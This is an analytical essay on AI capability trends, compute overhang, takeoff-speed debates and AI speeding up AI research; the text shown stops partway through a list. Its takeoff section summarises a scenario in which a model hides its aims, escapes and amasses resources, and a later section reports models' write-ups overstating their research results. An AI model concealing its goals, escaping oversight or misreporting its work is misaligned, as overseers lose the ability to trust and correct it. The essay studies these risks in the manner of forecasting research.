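The compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra is based on the chip count Revell reported. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* points out. In its announcement, OpenAI credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which doesn't indicate how much each contributed.

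Astra scored 166 at its launch in September 2026, almost exactly on trend. It scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, while the gain expected from the trend was a little over 2 points. The gain was larger than expected mostly because Sol had scored 2 points below the trend.

The improvement was uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra completed 69% of the tasks on a test of business workflows, compared with 60% for Sol. On a test of factual knowledge, Astra's accuracy rose only modestly, but its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, fell from 92% to 51%. On a test of long office projects, its analysis improved but its presentation got worse.

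Astra also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had made one of its large gains five months earlier. A jump in capability is harder to measure when results on so many tests are already close to the maximum score.

SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, the largest site, but its models have fallen further behind. Grok 4.20 was 5.5 points below the trend in February 2026, and Grok 4.6 was 8.3 points below it in August, or seven months behind. In the 13 months between Grok 4 and Grok 4.6, the company's score rose by 9.2 points while the trend rose by 15.5. Owning the most chips in one place hasn't been enough to lead, but it isn't clear how much of Colossus 2 went into any of these models, so their scores don't show what a run across the whole site could do. The gap also depends on the task. Grok 4.6 completed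 67% of the business workflows, only 2 percentage points less than Astra.

### Claude Fable 5.2

The score that most resembles a sudden jump so far came on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's September projection put the trend at 167.9 on that date, with a 90% prediction interval reaching 173.9. Fable 5.2 was therefore 6 points, or about five months, ahead of the trend, at the edge of what ordinary scatter would explain.

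Fable 5.2's exact lead over the trend is uncertain because Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169 since its launch. If the refit had raised all the top models by 3 points, the trend would rise too, and Fable 5.2 would be only about two and a half months ahead of it. If new results had raised only Astra's score, Fable 5.2 would still be five months ahead of the trend, and Astra would have been three months ahead of it.

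The second reading looks more likely. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Epoch's new statistical method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. They also give a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Such high confidence would be surprising if Astra still led by only 2 points, as it did in September. But they call the Fable 5.2 score "just one data point" and don't conclude that progress has accelerated again.

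It is unclear whether a larger training run contributed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the new models as up to 30% faster than their predecessors and cheaper to use. A much larger model would normally be slower and more expensive to run. However, Anthropic could have trained a model of the same size for longer, or run a larger one on faster chips at a lower profit margin.

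Inference compute may also have raised the score. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first of 74 on Artificial Analysis' own index, but the model wrote 275 million tokens to complete the tests, nearly four times the median. Each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 on average. A benchmark score at the highest setting therefore reflects both the training run and the compute used during the test.

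In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the model no better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for long or difficult tasks. In pre-release testing, the new models solved two open problems in black-hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

The next few record scores should show whether Fable 5.2 is an outlier or the trend has changed. The September trend reaches a score of 174 in about mid-April 2027. By then, the best score should still be near 174 if Fable 5.2 is an outlier, near 180 if the trend has shifted up once but kept its old slope, and near 186 if the slope has doubled. Hong noted that GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index by mid-November. A second company reaching the top so soon makes an isolated outlier less likely.

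## Arguments that one run could cross a decisive threshold

The largest lead any model has had over the earlier trend on general capability indexes is about five months. Some theorists expect a far larger jump, in which one AI system passes a threshold and far surpasses everyone else within weeks or days. Most of their arguments are older than today's language models and draw on physics, evolution and economics. Recent training runs can test only some of the premises.

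### A chain reaction of improvements

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any human could design an even cleverer one, which could do the same again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at MIRI, asked what would have to be true for this to happen and illustrated the question with a nuclear reactor.

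In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction depends on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For an AI, $k$ would be the amount of further improvement it can find with each unit of improvement it already has. If $k$ is below 1, one unit of improvement leads to a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

That is 2 units if $k$ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If $k$ is 1 or above, the process doesn't stop by itself.

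The speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, ran at $k = 1.0006$ and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons appear with a delay. If all the neutrons had appeared immediately, the same $k$ would have doubled output every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks AI could be like the faster case, because an AI can rewrite its software or rent more chips without waiting for new factories.

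His scenario has four premises.

1. An AI can make major gains by doing better computer science than its human inventors.
2. It can do so with computing power that it already has or can quickly obtain.
3. It can keep reinvesting these gains until it is far better than humans at solving problems.
4. It can turn this advantage into power in the physical world, starting from existing technology.

More computing power in a training run could raise $k$, just as more uranium does in a reactor. Yudkowsky imagined an incautious group giving a promising AI a hundred thousand times as much computing power, whereas a million-GPU run is only about nine times as large as the largest runs of early 2026. He saw no way to estimate how likely this route was, and he thought software had mattered more than hardware in the history of AI. Better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can do,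 so the threshold can't be expected at any fixed amount. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a threshold at a million GPUs, but it gives no more reason to expect one there than at a hundred thousand or ten million.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in a debate that he and Yudkowsky held on their blogs in late 2008. He argued that progress comes from many small insights, which many teams find and others soon copy or buy. On this view, no single AI can contribute more than a tiny part of total progress. The whole economy would speed up, perhaps until it doubled every one to twelve months, but no one project would pull far ahead. Yudkowsky conceded that sharing had sped up progress in open-source chess programs, which made Hanson's view more plausible to him.

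AI companies currently catch up with each other quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra joined Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch's index within about a week. This fits Hanson's view, but Yudkowsky's scenario also allows for a close race. If self-improvement became fast enough, a one-week lead could become insurmountable. We can't tell from today's small leads whether that could happen.

### The leap from chimpanzees to humans

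The best-known argument from nature compares humans with our closest relatives.

1. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy.
2. Humans have landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees have built nothing remotely comparable.
3. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two, and later improvements don't seem to have taken evolution longer than earlier ones.
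4. AI may therefore reach a point where a modest change brings an enormous gain.

This would be an argument for larger training runs if brain size explained the difference, but Yudkowsky himself thinks most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms. Evolution can change an organ's size fairly easily, so if a brain four times as large had been enough, our ancestors would probably have become human much sooner.

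He does think better algorithms made a larger brain more valuable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When its algorithms improved, it could have shrunk and done the same work with less energy. Instead it grew, which suggests that more brain tissue had become more useful. The equivalent for AI would be a new method that increases the benefit of a larger run.

Language models provide some evidence about size alone. If developers increase parameters and data together, a model four times as large needs 16 times the compute. Compute for the largest runs grew about 3,200-fold between GPT-3 and early 2026, enough for nearly three such steps. Capability rose enormously over that period, but no single increase in size produced a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, though parameters and brain tissue are only loosely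 comparable, and it is little evidence about the effect of better algorithms.

Another objection is that humans may owe most of their success to language, which lets people build on what others have learned. A species can gain that ability only once, and language models already learn from humanity's accumulated writing, so a larger run can't repeat that gain. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed this threshold. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas copies of an AI might share them completely.

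Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different answer in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argued that evolution favoured chimpanzees that had more surviving offspring, and that teaching or inventing tools did little to increase that number. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore go untried for millions of years. AI developers are always looking for usefulness, so they should find such changes earlier and in smaller steps. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution.

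*Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds Christiano's answer plausible but not fully convincing. Culture may become useful abruptly even if selection favours it all along. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$. The skill then lasts for an average of

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

attempts at copying, counting the one that fails. That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable within a short time.

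Human researchers also overlook simple ideas. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Developers may fail to train for the skills that matter most because some are hard to measure. Those skills could then appear as by-products of other training, much as the ability to do science did in human evolution.

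The post gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. It gives only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. These are rough guesses, and the objections moved the post's view only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

### Weaker versions usually come first

Christiano's main case for gradual change has two premises.

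1. A worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it usually comes first.
2. A somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have nearly as much impact.

If both are true, the world will have changed a great deal before the most powerful system appears. The same applies to one enormous training run, because somebody will probably have trained a slightly smaller model first.

"Gradual" here is still fast by ordinary standards. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. He still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

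The history of language models strongly supports the first premise. Every frontier model so far has had weaker predecessors, and companies usually train smaller versions before a large run. The second premise is less secure, because a small gain in capability can bring a large gain in practical value. The argument also assumes that somebody trains the intermediate models, which may not happen after a long pause.

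### Two scenarios that don't depend on a record training run

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, tell a story about an AI called Sable, which they offer as an illustration rather than a forecast. The story has four main steps.

1. A company builds a model with long-term memory that reasons much better when it can use more chips in parallel.
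2. The company lets it work on famous maths problems for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs.
3. During that time, the model finds ways around the limits its training gave it and begins to pursue its own aims.
4. It hides this from the company, escapes and gathers resources until humans can no longer stop it.

The run in the story takes 3.2 million GPU-hours, which a million GPUs would supply in just over three hours. A 100-day run on the same GPUs would use 750 times as many GPU-hours. The decisive step happens while an already capable model is solving problems, not during pretraining. The scenario therefore depends much more on the model's design and aims than on the size of its training run.

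Models solve more problems when they can reason for longer, and companies can test part of this by measuring how quickly the benefit grows as they add chips. Christiano's argument applies here too, since a company would normally try shorter runs first. Those runs would give a useful warning only if the model showed its aims in them, and in the story it learns to hide them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, also expects a jump. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that it will come from a new kind of algorithm.

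1. The human brain proves that a learning algorithm can master science and technology from limited experience.
2. Language models work differently and won't reach that level through scale alone.
3. The brain's core learning algorithm is fairly simple, so a small team could discover something similar.
4. Once such an algorithm works at all, only a little more research will separate an unimpressive system from one far beyond human ability.

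If Byrnes is right, even a successful million-GPU run of a language model won't produce the jump. Christiano sees no good reason to expect a single missing ingredient of this sort. Byrnes replies that gradual progress also needs an explanation, because something has to slow each stage down. He argues that once researchers have the right algorithm, the remaining obstacles may be easy to remove.

Recent language models are evidence against his second premise to the extent that they keep improving at research and other open-ended work. But we can't infer from them how quickly an undiscovered algorithm would improve.

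### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts looked for similar events in other technologies. It measured each sudden advance by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new machine raised it by 150, the discontinuity would be about 150 years. According to Discover magazine, the project originally defined a moderate discontinuity as more than 10 years and a large one as more than 100. AI Impacts called an advance robust only if it remained large under reasonable changes to the method.

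*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that AI Impacts studied 37 technological trends and found ten large, robust discontinuities. Another five robust discontinuities each represented between 10 and 100 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, since updated) also lists 53 events that were smaller or less robust.

AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that its researchers deliberately looked for discontinuities, so ten in 37 is probably far above the usual rate at which technologies make such a leap. In a separate rough count, *a prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumed that a third of these would hold up under closer study, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, and says even that may be too high.

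Nuclear weapons are the most extreme example of a sudden jump in technology. Explosive power per kilogram rose by the equivalent of about 6,000 years of earlier progress. High-temperature superconductors, discovered in 1986, are another example. Both jumps came from new physics or new materials, and nobody could have made an atomic bomb by building a larger conventional one.

Size alone can also break a trend if somebody pays for it. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about six times the size of any other ship, and nobody built a larger one for about four decades. It failed commercially. A company that put an unusual share of its money into one training run could likewise create an outlier without finding a new principle or starting a faster trend.

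The historical rate is hard to apply to AI because AI progresses so quickly. Ten years of progress at the current trend would be 140 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so an AI jump could have serious consequences and still be much too small for AI Impacts to count. The historical record suggests that very large jumps are rare, but it provides little evidence on whether a model could suddenly get one year ahead.

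*Continuing the takeoffs debate* adds that AI differs from most of these technologies because the compute available for training grows exponentially and an automated training process makes most of the detailed design choices. A better comparison might be research that depends on DNA sequencing, which also became exponentially cheaper.

### What a smooth record can't rule out

The Chicago reactor shows why earlier measurements may give little warning of a threshold. As physicists pulled out a control rod six inches at a time, output rose after each step and then levelled off. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, used the theory of neutrons to predict that output would keep climbing after another twelve inches, and it did. A forecaster who had only the earlier measurements might have expected it to level off again.

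AI researchers have no equivalent theory. Scaling laws predict loss, and benchmarks measure what models can already do, but researchers can't use either to predict where $k$ would reach 1. Christiano would expect a smooth record of progress, but that record is also possible on Yudkowsky's view as long as no model has reached the threshold.

The record should still change people's minds a little. Suppose gradual progress made the smooth record of recent years 90% likely, while a threshold somewhere ahead made it 60% likely. Somebody who started out undecided should then put the chance of gradual progress at

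$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6} = 60\%.$$

The two likelihoods are invented, but they show why a few more years of progress on trend can't settle the dispute. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are more direct evidence about Yudkowsky's third premise. No benchmark yet tests whether an AI could use superior problem-solving to gain control of the physical world.

### How compute overhang builds up

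A compute overhang could undermine the argument that weaker versions come first, because the next run could skip several intermediate sizes.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, the top of Epoch AI's estimated range of four to five times, and a company normally starts a larger run every six months. The company then starts no larger runs for a year, while its supply of chips keeps growing.

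| Time | Compute with regular runs | Compute with a one-year gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | No run |
| 12 months | 5 | 5 |

Five times more compute adds about 6 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, by Ho and colleagues' average. A year of better methods adds another 7 if research continues during the gap. The new model would therefore gain about 13 points at once instead of in two steps of 6 or 7.

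If a company paused for a year between models, its next model would be no further ahead than if the company had never paused. The step between the two models would be larger, but the later one would not be above the trend. The main loss would be the model in between, which customers and safety researchers could have tested. If the pause also stopped research on methods, the new model would end up below the trend.

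A longer gap is riskier because the next run's results are harder to predict. After three years, the run could be 125 times as large. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that their scaling law was reliable for only about a tenfold increase, so developers would be extrapolating much too far. They could avoid this by training intermediate models first, even if they had enough chips for the largest run. Companies might also build fewer chips during a long pause, which would make the overhang smaller.

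A new site creates an overhang if a company uses much more of it for one run than it used before. Existing fleets also have some room for larger runs. If OpenAI used its whole fleet for 100 days instead of the estimated 17.5%, it could do a run 5.7 times as large, which would add nearly 7 points, or about six months of progress. That would barely meet the strict definition of a jump. It would require OpenAI to connect all its sites, stop its experiments and stop serving customers for more than three months.

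New methods can create the largest overhang, because they can suddenly make existing chips more useful. According to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, steady growth in compute smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas if insight and compute substitute for each other, but if they complement each other, an idea produces a larger jump the later it arrives. If compute grows fivefold each year, a method discovered five years later can immediately use 3,125 times as much compute.

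Reasoning models are the clearest recent example of unused potential in existing compute. Developers had used little of their compute for RL, so they could expand it without waiting for new data centers. The unused potential would be far greater for a new algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects, because companies could run it in data centers they had already built for language models.

Some people worry about overhang and therefore prefer steady development to a pause followed by a sudden restart. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues more broadly for reaching powerful AI soon but gradually. This approach only helps if people learn from the intermediate models how to make the later ones safe.

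### Anthropic's delayed run

Anthropic now offers a small real example. In September 2026 its chief executive called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). According to his announcement, the run will move from November to January (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

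The resulting overhang is tiny. If Anthropic's available compute grows fivefold a year, waiting six more weeks allows a run about 20% larger, which adds 0.7 points on Epoch's index, or just under three weeks of progress. Six weeks of better methods would add another 0.8 points if research continued at its normal pace. The model would arrive six weeks late with almost six weeks of extra progress, so Anthropic would be roughly back on its earlier path. Moving researchers from capabilities to safety would make the real delay longer.

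The median estimate from forecasters at the AI Futures Project is that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). For the effect to be so small, most progress towards those capabilities would have to be independent of when this one run starts. Research at Anthropic would have to continue largely as before, other companies would have to keep going, and the later run would have to recover much of the lost time. The estimate would be too low if this model were the one to cross a threshold, because the delay would then postpone dangerous capabilities by the full six weeks.

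Amodei nevertheless called the delay very substantial. He compared it with the lead of one American company over another, which is rarely more than a few months. Six weeks can use up much of that lead while hardly changing when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous level. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take a slowdown of many years, and probably an international agreement, because the United States isn't far enough ahead of China to slow down that long alone. Such a slowdown would need rules about how companies use the chips they accumulate, or it would create the overhang that a six-week delay avoids.

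## When a new model speeds up the research behind the next

Yudkowsky's chain reaction depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, which AI companies have begun to measure in their own research. A million-GPU run could lead to a jump indirectly through this process. The resulting model might score no higher than the trend predicts but still be good enough at AI research to speed up the development of later models.

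The loop works like this:

1. A company finishes a training run and gives the new model to its own researchers, often before customers get it.
2. The model writes code, runs experiments and monitors training, so the researchers can test more ideas each month.
3. Some ideas turn out to be compute multipliers, changes in methods or data that let the same compute train a better model.
4. The company uses them in its next run, and the new model is better than more chips alone would have made it.
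5. That model helps the researchers more than its predecessor did, and the loop starts again.

Many people call this recursive self-improvement. According to a research note from METR (July 2026), some mean any feedback from models to research, while others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential or to run without humans. By the first definition, it is already happening. People disagree about whether each round will be faster than the last.

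### A simple model of AI research

Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that combines the two:

$$s = L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

Here $s$ is the speed at which methods improve, $L$ is research labour from people and AI together, and $K$ is the compute for experiments. Each is expressed as a multiple of its value without help from AI.

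Suppose a new model does as much for a company as making all its researchers work four times as fast, while the compute for experiments stays on its old path. Methods then improve $4^{0.55} \approx 2.1$ times as fast. But better methods are only part of progress. Ho and colleagues attribute about 55% of it to them and the rest to growth in training compute, which continues as before. The overall pace is therefore

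$$0.55 \times 2.1 + 0.45 \approx 1.6$$

times the old one. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Research labour | Compute for experiments | Speed of improvement in methods | Overall pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | Unchanged | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | Unchanged | 3.5 times | 2.4 times |
| Unchanged | 4 times | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 4 times | 2.6 times |

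A company would need about 6.6 times as much labour to double the overall pace through labour alone. Ajeya Cotra of METR estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the pace takes 4 to 9 times as much labour at first and perhaps 10 times after several months, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

That last point decides whether the loop keeps accelerating. Suppose that each time better methods double the efficiency of training, the resulting models multiply research labour by $x$, while the search for the next doubling slows by a factor of $y$ because the remaining ideas are harder. With the compute for experiments fixed, research speeds up from one round to the next only if

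$$x^{0.55} > y.$$

If the search slows by a factor of 1.4, for example, labour has to grow by a factor of more than 1.8 each time. Nobody has measured $x$ well. METR's note calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the analysis.

### Whether more labour can replace chips

In Tadepalli's formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. A harsher formula treats the two as hard to exchange:

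$$s = \frac{1}{0.55/L + 0.45/K}$$

With unchanged compute, $s$ can never exceed $1/0.45$, or about 2.2, however much labour the company has.

| Research labour | Speed, Tadepalli's formula | Speed, harsher formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.2 |

The formulas give nearly the same result for a fourfold gain, but their results for a hundredfold gain differ almost sixfold. Small gains measured today are therefore a poor guide to what a far better AI researcher could achieve.

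The case for the harsher formula is that some experiments can't be made smaller. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out takes a large run. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes this kind of objection to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a tenth of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast. On the other side, more labour can get more research out of the same chips. Researchers with time to spare can look for bugs before an experiment starts, stop a hopeless one early and think harder about which to run.

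A similar limit applies within a researcher's day. In another July note, METR asked what an eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic implies about research. In one of its scenarios, coding becomes at least 23 times as fast and researchers shift most of their time to other work, but they get only 2.75 times as much done overall.

Experts disagreed before most of this evidence existed. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop about automated AI research, which some observers expect to bring rapid acceleration and others regard as a "mundane extension" of existing software tools. In its first note, METR lists data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as possible bottlenecks. METR doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

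### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators did work equivalent to two and a half full-time jobs at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

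They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The public part of their evidence comes from Anthropic's private version of the Epoch index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

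METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more when progress first picked up in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. AI also hadn't started to make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers spoke of "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had full access to this evidence and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes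 that METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but the public can't see the details behind this judgement.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of overall progress because of AI. She reads METR's findings as a sign that the company has already crossed it.

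Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but puts AI's share of it below 50%. He argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them proportionally more compute for experiments, and that part of the gain came from this compute. METR ruled out growth in training compute as a cause, but that may not cover compute used for experiments. If labour and experiment compute grew by the same factor, the formula attributes 55% of the gain to labour, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The division is somewhat artificial, though, because Anthropic might not have bought the extra compute if its researchers hadn't become more productive.

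His point has a larger effect on how much AI must be helping. If experiment compute grows in step with labour, doubling the overall pace takes only 2.8 times as much of each, rather than 6.6 times as much labour alone. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a speed-up of about 12 times as some support for her tenfold estimate. People are more likely to notice and remember the tasks a model has sped up than the ones it hasn't, so the lower figure seems at least as plausible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers compute allocation as one of three measures, and a longer public record of it would help to settle the question.

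### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

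Doubling the completion rate can more than double the benefit. Suppose each task takes a researcher three hours by hand. With an agent, the researcher spends half an hour setting up and checking each attempt, then does the failed tasks by hand. In March the average task would have taken 2.8 hours, only slightly less than three. In October it would have taken 2.1 hours, making the work 1.4 times as fast. The actual effect depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If they gave the agents harder tasks in October, the models improved more than the percentages suggest.

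Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment in the organisation. The forecasting group FutureSearch notes that, according to Argon's model card, the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research have not been reached. FutureSearch gives roughly a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one by the end of 2027.

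Yet in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). He may have been using the looser definition, in which any help from AI counts.

### Tests of whether AI can invent a method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

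Agents failed in a similar way on whole research projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies. In each, agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Models do far better when a computer can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated in March 2026 that publicly available models could complete half of the software projects of this kind that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. They could reliably finish only much shorter projects.

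### How all these findings can be true

AI can speed up research without inventing anything. If people supply the ideas and agents write the code, run the tests and watch the training, methods can improve faster even though the agents would fail at Epoch's task. The formula counts both coming up with ideas and carrying them out as labour, but only carrying them out has become much cheaper. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one. These ratings are a better guide to the remaining bottlenecks than any single test.

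AI could also have helped Google DeepMind's researchers a good deal without a clear change in the company's index. If AI had made them 1.5 times as productive, with no extra compute for experiments, the formula gives an overall pace only 1.14 times the old one. On a scale that normally rises by 14 points a year, that is one extra point in six months, about as much as a refit can move a score. AI help may even have been necessary to keep progress steady as ideas became harder to find. That would partly reconcile the October finding with Kavukcuoglu's remark, although "no significant speed-up" still fits poorly with "a major factor".

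The companies may also differ. METR's figure is for Anthropic alone, and it covers tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning works best. Twice the pace on those tasks could mean a much smaller speedup on open-ended work.

### One sudden step or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a single model that changed the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue from public models alone that Anthropic took one step up at Mythos and otherwise kept to its old rate. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, because they continue the faster climb and raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Earlier in the year, Todd cautioned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point, perhaps the product of a rise in training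 compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

Anthropic's return to its old line with Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after the Mythos announcement, is weak evidence for or against the loop. Researchers need months to turn a better assistant into better methods, and more time to train a model with them, so Opus 4.7 came much too early to benefit from work done with Mythos. Mythos probably owed little to the loop either, since Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to human research. Later models are a better test. METR found that AI has been the main cause of the acceleration since late 2025, which suggests that the acceleration began for other reasons before the loop took over.

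The evidence so far fits a gradual acceleration over several models better than a sudden change after one. OpenAI's completion rate took seven months to double. Even a sudden gain in labour would take time to show up in capability, because a company working at 1.6 times the old pace needs about eight months to get five months ahead of the old trend.

A million-GPU model would probably continue this pattern. Nine times as much compute is worth about seven months of progress, by Ho and colleagues' average. If that raised the odds of success on OpenAI's tasks as much as the seven months to October did, agents would complete about 71% of them, and the three-hour tasks in the earlier example would go 2.2 times as fast instead of 1.4. That would be a valuable improvement in one part of the work, but the larger experiments would take as long as before.

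The danger is that such gains compound. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. At twice the old pace, the next year's worth of progress takes six months. If each year's worth of progress doubles the pace again, the next three take three months, six weeks and three weeks, so all four fit into a little over 11 months. If each raises the pace by only 20%, the four take 19 months, and if the pace stays at twice the old one, they take 24. The first takes six months in all three cases, so even if scores match the new trend exactly for the next six months, they won't show which path the companies are on.

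## Swarms of smaller systems as an alternative

A company can also get more out of its GPUs by running many copies of a model it already has. An agent is a model that uses tools and keeps working in a loop, and people often call a large group of agents a swarm. In September 2026, OpenAI set about ten thousand agents to work on one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Within 88 hours, they had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of water and air, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

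Extra copies can add capability in four ways:

- **Repeated attempts:** many agents try the same task, and somebody picks out a right answer.
- **Division of labour:** each agent does one part of the task.
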